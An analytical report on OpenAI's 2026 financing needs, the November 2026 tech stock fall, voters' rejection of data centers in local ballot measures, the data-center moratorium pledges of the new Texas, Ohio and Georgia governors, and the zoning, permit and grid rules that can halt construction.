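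In July, OpenAI told investors that it expected negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, meaning that it would spend that much more than it took in, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). Even if OpenAI had already burned this year's full $45 billion by September, $233 billion would remain, about $100 billion more than it had in the bank. So it needs at least another $100 billion from investors or lenders by 2030, even if sales go to plan.

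Under the plan, revenue would triple to about $105 billion in 2027. Starting the year from a run rate of $50 billion, OpenAI would have to grow about 40% every quarter, reaching a run rate of around $190 billion by the end of the year. Its run rate seems to have grown faster than that in the third quarter of this year, but its revenue rose only 18% in the second quarter.

### The funding round and the listing

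The round that Friar confirmed is smaller than the one OpenAI first proposed. In September the company sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. According to Dina's *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (2026), it lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion in late October and the target to about $20 billion a week later, as AI shares fell and some investors reduced their commitments. This account is hard to reconcile with Friar's resistance to the idea that OpenAI had scaled back.

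财联社 describes the $1.25 trillion as the valuation before new money, although it misprints the figure as $1.25 billion. New investors putting in $20 billion would own about 1.6% of the company whether or not the valuation includes their money. The distinction matters more for Friar's claim, in EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026), that the price is almost one and a half times that of the previous round. OpenAI was worth $730 billion before that round, according to CFO Dive, and the round brought in $122 billion, making $852 billion. Friar's comparison works only with the $852 billion valuation. Comparing the valuations before new money in both rounds gives a larger increase of about 71%.

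Investors from the United Arab Emirates, including the state-backed fund MGX, were likely to be the largest backers. As part of the deal, OpenAI would get an option to lease new computing capacity in the region, which would let it expand where American voters have no say. Founders Fund, Coatue, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz also planned to invest. Unlike the companies that dominated the previous round, most of these investors have no chips or cloud services to sell to OpenAI, so they have to make their money back on the shares.

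The first $11 billion arrived on the day Friar spoke. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the total had reached $15 billion by 12 November. If so, OpenAI was still $5 billion short. At the start of December, it was giving investors more time. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (2026) reports that some investors complained about how little they could see of the company's finances and how fast it was spending. An adviser to wealthy clients told the Financial Times that none of them was interested.

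The $5 billion shortfall hardly matters in cash terms, since it equals about six weeks of the gap between OpenAI's spending and its income. But OpenAI used to raise more than it asked for. If $20 billion is hard to raise at a $1.25 trillion valuation, the $100 billion or more that OpenAI needs by 2030 will be harder to raise on the same terms.

A stock market listing is the obvious source of money. CFO Dive reported this spring that OpenAI was preparing to list by late 2026, but the company now aims for the first half of 2027. Dina reports that two investors told the Financial Times OpenAI might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless market sentiment improves quickly. The SEC's confidential review of the June filing also has to end before the listing, because US rules require a company to publish its registration statement at least 15 days before it starts presenting the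 shares to investors. A listing by June 2027 would therefore make OpenAI's accounts public by that spring or early summer. The accounts should also be useful to lenders. OpenAI plans to use debt to fund its growth, but borrowing is expensive because it has no credit rating from the major agencies.

### The market fall of 5 November

Investors were already selling AI shares before the election. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite set a record on 6 October and had lost 7.8% by 30 October. On 5 November it fell 5.5% and ended about 12% below the record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). 财联社 called it the index's worst day in 19 months. Chipmakers and newer cloud companies, the businesses most closely tied to building AI infrastructure, led the decline.

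In its story about Friar's interview, Reuters blamed the day's $2.5 trillion loss on the election alone. Its market report, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), also cited worries about financing and the returns on AI spending. These accounts do not estimate how much each cause contributed to the loss.

The index fell 5.5% on Thursday and ended 12% below its record, so it must have closed about 7% below the record on Wednesday, the day after the vote. The index was then slightly higher than on the Friday before the election. Investors presumably knew the broad result by Wednesday's close, but they had not yet sold on balance. Perhaps they needed a day to work out what the new governors and ballot measures would mean for construction. Roughly two-thirds of the fall from the October record came before the vote, so it is hard to treat the election as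 the main cause of the autumn's decline, though it is a more plausible explanation for Thursday's drop.

The election and borrowing costs are also connected. *CFOs face a tough choice on AI spending as borrowing costs rise* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Mark Williams, a former Federal Reserve bank examiner, told finance chiefs the following week that regulatory uncertainty lowers the growth investors expect from a project and so reduces its value. He advised them to assume that the cost of capital was rising. A lender who fears a moratorium will want a higher rate, so political risk can raise financing costs.

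Williams expected weaker borrowers to suffer more than highly rated technology companies, and he has mostly been right. On the day of the fall, Google announced a $17 billion data center in Wyoming. Investors were still funding AI, but more selectively. Later in November, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest share listing ever, while OpenAI was struggling to finish a round a quarter that size.

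The wider market hasn't recovered. Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). On 4 December, the day after the Journal published its report on OpenAI's revenue, the Nasdaq lost another 2.4%. CoreWeave, which rents chips to OpenAI, fell 12%, and Nvidia about 8%. Energy companies and contractors that help build data centers also fell, according to 卓 and 陈's *钱”途未卜？* (2026), a Chinese report from the Global Times. A hostile Senate hearing for Nvidia's chief executive caused some of that day's losses, but OpenAI's disappointing quarter also helped lower the value of companies throughout its supply chain.

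### What two percentage points cost

The Federal Reserve's benchmark interest rate stood at 3.75–4% at the end of October. Companies pay more because lenders add a margin for risk, and these margins were widening for some borrowers. In *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh's warning to AI investors*, Estrada (2026) reports that Warsh rejected the idea that high expected returns let AI investors ignore interest rates.

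A gigawatt of computing capacity costs approximately $50 billion to build and can bring in about $10 billion of revenue a year. The numbers are Friar's, as a podcast host relayed them in a summary by Shortform (2026). Suppose that a builder borrows the whole sum and pays only the interest. A rise of two percentage points then adds:

$50 billion × 0.02 = $1 billion a year

That is a tenth of the revenue from the site. A builder that borrowed only half the money would pay half as much extra. Most loans also require repayment of the principal, so the table shows the yearly payment under several repayment periods. The 7% starting rate is an assumption.

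| How the builder repays $50 billion | Yearly payment at 7% | Yearly payment at 9% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest only | $3.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Over 20 years | $4.7 billion | $5.5 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Over 10 years | $7.1 billion | $7.8 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Over 5 years | $12.2 billion | $12.9 billion | $0.7 billion |

The repayment period matters far more than the two points. If lenders want repayment within five years because they think the chips will be out of date by then, the payments exceed the site's $10 billion of revenue, even before electricity and staff costs. Over twenty years, the payments take about half of that revenue. Buildings and power lines can last that long, but chips almost certainly can't, so a realistic loan package would have a repayment period somewhere in between.

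Higher interest rates raise costs at sites that still need financing, above all the one in Pike County, but not at campuses whose builders have already borrowed at a fixed rate. A two-percentage-point rise would add as much as $8 billion a year to the cost of financing the Pike County site's 8 GW of computing, assuming interest-only loans. SB Energy would pay this first, and whether it could pass any of it on to OpenAI depends on a lease that neither company has published.

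The $50 billion per gigawatt clearly includes chips. At that rate, the 3.2 GW campus in Effingham County would cost $160 billion, eight times the $20 billion that OpenAI has announced. The announced figure presumably covers the buildings and little of the equipment inside them. Local officials who compare projects by price should check whether each figure includes the equipment.

### Demand against commitments

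Friar's case for building is that OpenAI can sell whatever computing capacity it gets. In an interview summarised in The AI Corner's *OpenAI's $122B masterclass*, she said that compute is scarce this year ("if you want to buy more compute, good luck to you") and that supply looked limited in 2027 too. A data center started now will provide no usable capacity until late 2027 at the earliest, so a company that waits for revenue before building will be years late. On her estimate of $10 billion in annual revenue per gigawatt, a revenue run rate of $50 billion corresponds to 5 GW, which is not far from what OpenAI may have running by the end of this year. Revenue has almost tripled in a year, which is also a good reason to take the demand seriously.

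But her argument assumes that a shortage of computing capacity limits sales, and the autumn gave some evidence against this. OpenAI's run rate stood still during the months when Oracle was completing the Abilene campus. The Journal's sources pointed to customers who had not increased their spending as much as the company expected, rather than to a lack of capacity. Two months is a short time, and OpenAI may have used the new chips for training, which would not have given it more capacity to sell. But by early December The Information was also reporting unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental prices. If that continues, the shortage described by "good luck to you" in the spring of 2026 won't be a guide to 2028.

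Comparing OpenAI's $750 billion of commitments with its $50 billion of annual revenue can overstate the gap between what it has promised and what it earns, because the commitments fall due over several years. OpenAI also has a large cash reserve, and it won't pay for some of the capacity unless a partner delivers it.

A harsher test is to suppose that revenue stays at $50 billion throughout 2027 and costs don't change. OpenAI's revenue would then be $55 billion below plan, and it would burn about $95 billion that year instead of $40 billion. Counting the $11 billion or so it will burn in the current quarter and the $15 billion from the funding round, it would end 2027 with around $40 billion, less than six months of cash at that rate. In practice it would cut spending well before then. The easiest projects to cut would be those on which partners have not yet spent much.

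OpenAI has other ways to grow. ChatGPT advertising has reached a run rate of $3 billion, according to 박, and the company is preparing new models for cybersecurity and other markets. But advertising is only about 6% of the total and would have to grow enormously to offset a weak year in subscriptions and business sales. OpenAI's cash and its partners' borrowing are probably enough for the campuses already under construction, but Pike County and most of Effingham County depend on money that OpenAI has yet to earn or raise.

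## What voters decided about data centers in November 2026

The campuses in Pike and Effingham counties need public permission as well as money, and the vote on 3 November suggests that permission will be harder to get. Voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and all but one went against the industry.

Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, and defeated 13 that would have allowed or endorsed them, according to a count by Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an additional review for certain developments, including data centers.

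### What the 41 measures did

| Purpose of the measure | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Ban large ones, or ban all with narrow exceptions | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Halt development for six months | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Require a public vote on big projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin | Approved |
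| Introduce zoning in unincorporated areas | 2 | Adams County, Ohio | Approved |
| Attach conditions to tax breaks | 1 | Perry, Ohio | Approved |
| Express opposition (advisory) | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Express support (advisory) | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Defeated |
| Open particular land to data centers | 5 | Wilmington, Ohio (4); Boulder City, Nevada | Defeated |
| Uphold terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Ashville, Ohio | Defeated |
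| Add a review of certain developments | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota | Defeated |

Nine of the 41 measures were advisory and don't bind officials. The 17 bans matter most to a developer. In *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*, Gioino (2026) argues that voters wanted limits rather than outright bans, because most of the bans apply only above a certain size and would still allow a modest server farm. The distinction hardly matters for OpenAI. Several Ohio towns set the limit at 25 MW, which rules out anything on the scale of an OpenAI campus. A single building at Abilene supplies about four times that much power to its computers.

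News reports gave different totals, mainly because reporters counted different things. Gioino's figure of about 28 measures in 25 localities by Wednesday morning covers only measures that passed, so it excludes the 13 cases in which voters rejected a proposal that favoured data centers. The final number of approvals was 27, and the difference of one probably comes from early returns. Counts of towns are lower than counts of measures because Wilmington voted separately on four parcels of land. Counting Wilmington as one contest would make the result 37 out of 38.

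Sources disagree on the number of bans in Ohio. Ballotpedia counts eleven, while The Blade's *Ohio voters reject large data centers in all 10 communities* (2026) reports ten. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists five Ohio towns with outright bans, but Ballotpedia puts only three Ohio measures in that group, so it must regard at least two of his five as partial. Deciding what counts as a data center measure also takes some judgement. The Janesville rule, for example, covers any project costing more than $450 million on one former factory site. Redbud Consulting's tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), includes such rules if their purpose is to stop a data center. These disagreements don't change the direction of the result.

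### The votes in Ohio

Ohio held 21 of the 41 contests, in 18 communities. It was already the centre of local resistance, with 125 moratoriums in place before the election, according to Rogelberg's *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (2026).

| Place | What voters decided | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Perry | Hyperscale developers that seek tax breaks must post financial guarantees and meet noise limits | 87% in favour |
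| Trenton | Ban | 80% to 20% |
| Wilmington | No rezoning of four parcels for data centers | About 80% against rezoning |
| Sunbury | Ban above 25 MW | 79% to 21% |
| Hubbard | Ban | 76% to 24% |
| Piqua | Ban within city limits | About 2 to 1 |
| Grove City | Public vote on any project above 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day | 55% to 45% |

Voters in most of these towns had a particular project in mind. Amazon had proposed a $2 billion campus in Sunbury and was already building a 250 MW data center in Trenton. Hubbard's mayor has since said that a proposed 300 MW project there is dead. Piqua voters also recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, for approving a Meta data center the previous November, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*. The recall may matter more than the ban because it gives officials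 in other towns a personal reason to refuse a data center, even if those towns never hold a vote.

Perry's measure was among the mildest and had the largest majority, but Grove City's banned nothing and only just passed, so strictness alone does not explain the level of support. Grove City's rule also applies to other kinds of large development, as Harwood's failed proposal would have. Some voters may have been happy to restrict data centers but reluctant to hold up other projects, though two towns are too few to be sure.

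The measures did little direct damage to OpenAI's plans. There were none in Texas, New Mexico, Michigan or Georgia, and the Ohio places named in press reports are all outside Pike County. Port Washington, Wisconsin, one of OpenAI's host towns, had voted earlier in the year, by 2,710 to 1,371, to require voter approval before the city creates a tax district worth $10 million or more, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Cities use these districts to pay for a development's roads and pipes out of the extra property tax it brings in. The vote made future subsidies harder to grant but did not forbid construction.

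A bigger risk for OpenAI is a statewide vote. The group Conserve Ohio wants to amend the state constitution in 2027 to prohibit data centers that draw more than 25 MW. The Pike County campus is to draw 400 times as much. Putting an amendment on the ballot requires signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, or 413,487 for an attempt this year. Voters rejected data centers in 18 communities in November, but the record turnout also raised the number of signatures needed for a statewide ban. Kasler (2026), in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*, reports that the turnout has made the group's task harder.

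### What the three new governors promised

The Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had promised data center pauses, which differ in what they would stop and what would end them. State law determines whether a governor can impose a pause alone.

In Texas, Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Governor Greg Abbott, promised an "immediate moratorium on data centers" until the legislature passes protections for residents. *Democrat wins will slow data center construction* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes this as a moratorium on construction, but *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that she told a Texas television station it would apply to "any new permits". Her words support this narrower version, and the difference matters in Shackelford and Milam counties, where builders are already at work.

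Before ending the pause, she would require companies to hire skilled, licensed union workers, stop using non-disclosure agreements and prove that households won't pay more for electricity or water. She would also abolish their subsidies and make their water contracts unenforceable where a community's supply is at risk. Gina Hinojosa's campaign adds in *Hinojosa Calls for Data Center Moratorium Until Abbott Convenes Legislature* (2026) that local officials should be able to negotiate with developers or reject their projects. The legislature's next regular session starts on 12 January.

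In Ohio, Amy Acton called for a conditional moratorium. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, a developer could go ahead after agreeing to cover all its utility costs, use union labour and meet environmental standards. This is the easiest of the three for a rich company to accept, since it can meet the conditions by spending money. It could favour OpenAI's partners over smaller developers if the final terms are as simple as her campaign suggested.

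**Georgia.** Keisha Lance Bottoms promised a temporary statewide pause on new construction while the state assessed the effect on electricity bills, communities and the environment. Metro Atlanta led the country in data center space under construction in the first half of 2026, according to Bunch's *Where they stand* (2026). Construction had not begun on OpenAI's campus in Effingham County by election day, so a pause could delay it even if sites already under construction were exempt. Bluestein, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) report in *Data center crackdown emerges as Keisha Lance Bottoms’ first big test* that by December Bottoms was pushing for limits on tax breaks, while legal and political questions remained about the moratorium. She may still pursue the pause, but a change to the tax code would delay the Effingham campus less than a halt on building would.

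The day after the vote, Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of planned growth in US data center capacity, according to Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026).

### Republicans who wanted limits

Many Republicans had turned against data centers too. In November 2025, during a visit by Google's chief executive, Abbott called Texas "the epicenter of AI development." In June 2026, he told regulators to make data centers pay for the energy infrastructure they use. He halted approvals of new grid connections in August, and in September he told the state's environmental regulator not to issue permits to data centers until they completed audits of their power and water use. The freeze was therefore already in place when Texas voters chose Hinojosa. She had called his measures an election-year stunt and predicted on her campaign website that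 he would lift the freeze the day after the vote.

In Ohio, Acton's Republican opponent, Vivek Ramaswamy, had promised a moratorium on data center construction until the legislature acted, Gioino reports. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the Republican leaders of both Texas chambers had also made data centers a priority for the January session, though they asked for a balance with economic development. A political group backed by President Trump attacked Democrats for their links to data centers. OpenAI therefore can't assume that its difficulties would end if Republicans won these states back.

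### What people told pollsters

The pre-election polls that Cailian Press cited found opposition about 30 percentage points higher to a data center nearby than to data centers in general. Roughly three in ten Americans therefore seem willing to have more data centers, but not near them. More than 70% of respondents in the national poll that Gioino cites would also oppose a data center planned near them.

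The best documented state poll is from the University of Texas and its Texas Politics Project, which surveyed 1,200 registered voters from 5 to 13 August. Asked about building a data center in their community, 41% of voters said they would strongly oppose it and 16% would somewhat oppose it, while 10% would strongly support it and 20% would somewhat support it. Another 14% didn't know. The margin of error was 2.83 percentage points, so sampling error does not explain opposition's lead of 57% to 30%.

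In Ohio, 71% of respondents favoured a temporary ban on new data center construction in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, which Trapnell reports without its sample size. The share who oppose data centers altogether may be smaller, because a temporary ban also appeals to people who are undecided or would accept data centers under better rules. A governor who imposes a pause starts with broad support, but could lose some of it if the pause continues long after the legislature has passed new rules.

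### Why people object

Opponents of data centers gave rising power prices as their top reason in the national poll Gioino cites. The claim that data centers raise household bills needs separate evidence, but a voter who sees a higher bill and a new data center in the same year will naturally connect them.

Other complaints concern the site itself. Almost all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat, which the operator has to remove. Evaporative cooling does this efficiently but uses a lot of water. Closed cooling systems with large fans use far less water, but they usually need more electricity and can make more noise, so a developer who addresses one complaint may make another worse. Backup generators add noise and exhaust fumes when they run.

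Land is a particular concern in farming areas. Angela Huffman, a sixth-generation farmer who leads the campaign group Farm Action, told the Ohio Capital Journal about a proposal near Upper Sandusky, ten miles from her farm. The city has fewer than 7,000 residents, and the proposal called for a 150 MW gas plant on 46 acres, with a data center on 100 acres next door. The company behind the gas plant said it would not build, own or run the data center. In Texas, Brian Crawford, whose property borders a planned data center, spoke of losing his starry skies and quiet nights, and of dangerous traffic on two-lane roads, according to the Star-Telegram.

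Some of the opposition is older than the AI boom in these towns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) connects the results to anger over pollution and utility costs, and to a fight that Black environmental organisers have waged for years. Other opponents object to how developers and officials make decisions. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists local control among voters' concerns, and Hinojosa's attack on secrecy agreements appealed to the same concern.

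Finally, many people distrust AI itself. *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". Fear of losing jobs to AI also appears in campaign messages. These objections are the hardest for OpenAI to answer with promises to a host community. Paying for its own power lines might satisfy a resident who worries about bills, but it would not reassure one who thinks the product is dangerous.

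### The case supporters make

Supporters of data centers point first to money and jobs. A week after the vote, Ohio's largest business organisation announced a report finding that data centers had added more than $9 billion to the state's gross domestic product the previous year, according to Kasler's *Voters pushed back on data centers* (2026). That is roughly 1% of Ohio's economy. But the figure includes profits that go to owners in other states, so it overstates what Ohioans receive.

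Jobs could make a bigger difference locally. Lehane told reporters that an OpenAI facility in southern Ohio, presumably the one in Pike County, should create 2,500 long-term jobs paying an average of $80,000 a year, Seetharaman reports. He argued that the work would last because the hardware needs replacing every three to five years. The payroll would total $200 million a year, a very large gain for a county of fewer than 30,000 people. The usual objection that data centers employ few people after construction applies less to a campus of this size, though the jobs figure is OpenAI's own forecast.

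Georgia's outgoing Republican governor, Brian Kemp, said that poor parts of his state were begging for data centers because of the jobs, according to Hallas's *Kemp warns Lance Bottoms's anti-data center plan is dangerous for Georgia* (2026). A statewide pause would protect counties that don't want a data center, but it would also overrule those that do. Opponents who call for local control have to address this, because local control would also let a county approve a data center.

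Tax revenue is a good argument for data centers only where governments collect it. A Georgia state report estimated that tax breaks for data centers would cost the state $2.5 billion in revenue in 2026. The state could not have collected the full amount by ending the breaks, because some of the data centers would have gone elsewhere. But if many would have come anyway, Georgia is giving up revenue unnecessarily. Legislators from both parties seemed eager to change the system earlier this year but passed nothing.

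Trump defends data centers on the grounds of national competition. In September, he wrote that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centers. But people can agree that America needs more computing capacity to compete with China and still ask why a particular town should provide it. The town would bear all the noise for a benefit shared by the whole country, which may be why so many people accept data centers in general but oppose the nearest one.

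### Was the election a verdict on data centers?

Nationally, the Democratic victories were mostly not a rejection of the industry's building plans, though Seetharaman reported that many people interpreted them that way. In an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centers as the most important issue in deciding their vote, while 22% named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 3% picked AI as the country's most important problem. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) cite both polls in *Was this the AI election?* and conclude that no candidate could credibly claim to have won or lost because of AI.

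These numbers probably understate the effect, because a voter angry about data centers because of an electricity bill may well have answered "the economy". Democratic strategists believed the subject would win votes. Technology and AI ranked sixth among the topics of Democratic advertising, just ahead of crime, and the party's published guidance on campaign messages mentioned AI and data centers in almost half of the key battleground House races. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers" and won, though he might have won anyway in such a strong year for Democrats.

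After the results came in, Hashim judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* instead attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) take a middle position, that AI probably touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and corruption. This seems the most plausible account. Quiroz-Gutierrez also lists the cost of living, the Iran war and Trump's unpopularity, any of which would have hurt Republicans even if no data centers had been proposed.

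Bickerton cites a Newsweek analysis that found members of Congress who supported data centers were more likely to lose than those who opposed them. This is weak evidence, because if Republicans were more likely to support data centers, the same pattern would appear in any year when they lost heavily.

The governors' races don't clearly show what voters thought of data centers either. In Ohio, both candidates had promised a moratorium, so Acton's victory can't show that voters wanted one. In Texas, Governor Abbott had frozen permits, and his challenger, Hinojosa, wanted a longer freeze. The August poll that found 57% of Texans opposed to a data center in their community also found Abbott leading. The contrast was greater in Georgia, where Bottoms attacked her opponent, Rick Jackson, over his investments in data centers, although both had a history with the industry, according to Bluestein's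 *Bottoms, Jackson clash over data centers. Both have history with the industry* (2026).

The ballot measures are much better evidence because voters were deciding about data centers directly. But the places that voted were not a random sample of the country. A town with no proposed data center has little reason to petition for a referendum, and a town where few people object is unlikely to collect enough signatures. In Wilmington, where the city had rezoned land for a $6 billion data center, opponents needed 1,122 signatures to force a referendum and collected 1,529. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents needed around 5,000 signatures but gathered only about 2,800, so no vote was held.

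The results can also leave out places where opposition is strong. After opponents in Mason, Michigan, petitioned against the city's data center ordinance, the council repealed it rather than hold a vote. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on a tax incentive for a data center. Still, the places that voted probably make the country look more hostile to data centers than it is. Bans won 76% to 80% of the vote in Hubbard, Sunbury and Trenton, while about two-thirds of those with an opinion in the Texas poll opposed a local data center.

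This should reassure a company looking for sites less than it would a pollster. OpenAI needs approval from the places where somebody has proposed a very large campus, which are where petitions start, rather than from the average American town. Ballotpedia counts six earlier votes on data centers in 2026. Opponents won all six, bringing their record for the year so far to 46 wins in 47 votes. Three more measures are due in December: two on bonds for data centers in Clarksville, Arkansas, and a proposed ban in Mandan, North Dakota.

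## Which officials can stop or slow a data center

Many officials can hold up a large data center in the United States because different bodies control the things a developer needs: suitable land, environmental permits, a supply of power and usually a connection to the grid. The vote on 3 November changed local rules in a few dozen places, and in January Texas, Ohio and Georgia will get governors who promised to pause data centers. The effect on each project depends on which permissions it still lacks.

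| Permission | Who decides | What a refusal does | How a developer can fight it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning and site plan | City or county board, sometimes voters | Stops building on that land | Lawsuit; a judge may overturn an unlawful refusal or send it back to the board |
| Air and water permits | State environmental agency | Stops gas turbines, backup generators or ground clearing | Appeal within the state system, then court |
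| New power plants and lines | Utility commission or siting board | Leaves the site short of power | Appeal to the state courts |
| Grid connection | Utility and grid operator | Leaves a finished building without grid power | Complaint to the state or federal regulator, then court |
| Sales-tax exemption | Legislature, with an agency handling applications | Raises the cost but doesn't stop construction | Usually none without a signed agreement |
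| Wetlands, federal land, interstate power lines | Federal agencies | Depends on the site | Federal court |

### From the land to the switch

A city or county usually decides first. If the land isn't zoned for data centers, the developer has to ask the council to rezone it, and judges rarely overturn a refusal because elected councils have wide discretion over rezoning. If the zoning already allows data centers, the council generally has to approve any plan that meets its rules, so opponents have their best chance before the land is rezoned. A city or county can also stop taking applications while it writes new rules. Loudoun County, Virginia, the center of the country's largest data center cluster, voted for such a pause in September, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

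Texas counties have very little zoning power, so a data center outside city limits may need no land-use approval. This helps explain why Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa wants local officials to have the right to refuse data centers, which only the legislature can give to counties.

Under the federal Clean Air Act, a developer needs a permit before it starts building a major new source of pollution, such as a large gas plant. State environmental agencies issue most of these permits, so a campus that generates its own electricity depends more on the environmental agency and less on the grid operator. Neighbours can appeal against a permit, which may delay the developer by a year even if it wins.

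Before a data center can switch on, engineers study whether the grid can carry the new load, the utility builds the lines, and the grid operator gives final approval. By the time of that approval, the builder has spent nearly all the money. At Friar's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt and the 7% interest rate assumed earlier, a finished one-gigawatt data center would accrue about $290 million in interest for each month it stood idle. A month's delay over zoning costs far less, because the developer has bought little besides an option on the land.

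### What protects a project that has begun

American courts generally let developers finish projects they have lawfully started. In many states, a developer that has a valid permit and has spent substantial sums relying on it gains a vested right, which means later rules can't take the permission away. States differ on when this right begins. Legislatures also often include a grandfather clause in new laws to exempt existing projects.

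Texas protects developers from rule changes earlier than most states do. Chapter 245 of its Local Government Code requires a city or county to judge a project by the rules in force when the developer filed its first permit application. The chapter binds only local governments, so it does not protect developers from a freeze by the environmental regulator or the grid operator. Ohio's Supreme Court held in *Gibson v. Oberlin* (1960) that an owner whose application met the existing rules was entitled to a building permit, even though the city later changed those rules. Georgia's courts protect owners who hold permits or have spent heavily in reliance on officials' assurances.

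Amazon was already building a 250 MW data center in Trenton, Ohio, when 80% of voters approved a ban, Gioino reports. Ohio law lets a lawful use of land continue after a city changes its zoning, so Amazon should be able to finish and operate any building that already has its permits. Its claim to buildings it hasn't applied for would be weaker, and it would probably have no claim to expand onto neighbouring land. The exact wording of the ban would also matter. In Hubbard, where a 300 MW project was still a proposal, the mayor declared it dead after the vote. The projects were similar in size and the majorities were nearly the same, so the difference is probably due to how far each project had progressed.

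Contracts protect OpenAI less than permits do. OpenAI's lease in Pike County binds SB Energy, but it doesn't oblige Ohio to allow the campus. OpenAI's agreement with Georgia Power is stronger because the utility has promised to supply electricity. The US Constitution restricts state laws that impair contracts, but judges usually accept reasonable regulations that serve a public purpose. A state could therefore change some of the terms on which a data center operates without cancelling its contract.

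A new rule therefore mostly affects later sites, which for OpenAI are mainly the campuses in Pike and Effingham counties. But even a campus under construction can be vulnerable if it still needs a state permit or a grid connection, as Texas showed in August.

### How Texas paused grid connections

Texas Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data centers from joining the state's grid without needing a new law. On 3 August he ordered the state's utility commission and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, to audit every data center seeking a connection. The reason he gave in his letter was that some data centers had not answered a required survey of their water and power use (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026). Only 28 companies had responded, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

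The queue of projects waiting to connect to the grid gave Abbott another reason for his order. Developers had asked to connect more than 474 GW, over five times the Texas grid's record demand, and about 90% of the new requests came from data centers, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* that the queue held more than 1,800 projects, while the Texas Tribune had identified only 335 operating data centers and at least 248 planned ones. Regulators and the industry suspect that developers will never build much of what they have requested. An ERCOT executive said that the grid operator had already planned a similar check and that Abbott's order brought it forward.

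The pause was narrower than the headlines about it. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) sets out the terms:

| Kind of project | Could it connect during the pause? |
|---|---|
| Data center or cryptocurrency mine, 75 MW or more | No final approval until ERCOT has verified the projects |
| Data center or cryptocurrency mine, 25 to 75 MW | Yes, but the developer must answer questions about its effect on the community |
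| Factory or other large user, 75 MW or more | Yes |

Seventeen large projects were waiting only for permission to switch on. Their combined demand would reach 6,608 MW over five years, an average of about 390 MW each. ERCOT did not name them, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's Milam County campus is one. The first building there was due in October, and if it needed ERCOT's approval to draw power, the pause would have affected it just as it was about to open.

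To pass the audit, a developer has to show that it controls its site and has ordered the equipment that takes longest to arrive. It must also have put up $50,000 per megawatt as a financial commitment. That is $50 million for a gigawatt, a thousandth of what Friar says a gigawatt costs to build. This will deter a speculator with no backers, but not a rich company that wants to hold several places in the queue. Contracts and purchase orders are probably a better test. ERCOT's staff are also visiting some sites that are due to connect soon. If a project fails the audit or its developer does not respond, ERCOT will disqualify it from "Batch Zero", its first combined study of about 300 large loads.

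Abbott also required every project to disclose its tax breaks, expected power and water use, measures to protect neighbours, and owners. These answers go into a separate report on community impact. By 5 November, ERCOT had responses from 93% of 465 projects, a much higher rate than in the earlier survey, evidently because projects now risked losing a grid connection if they didn't respond.

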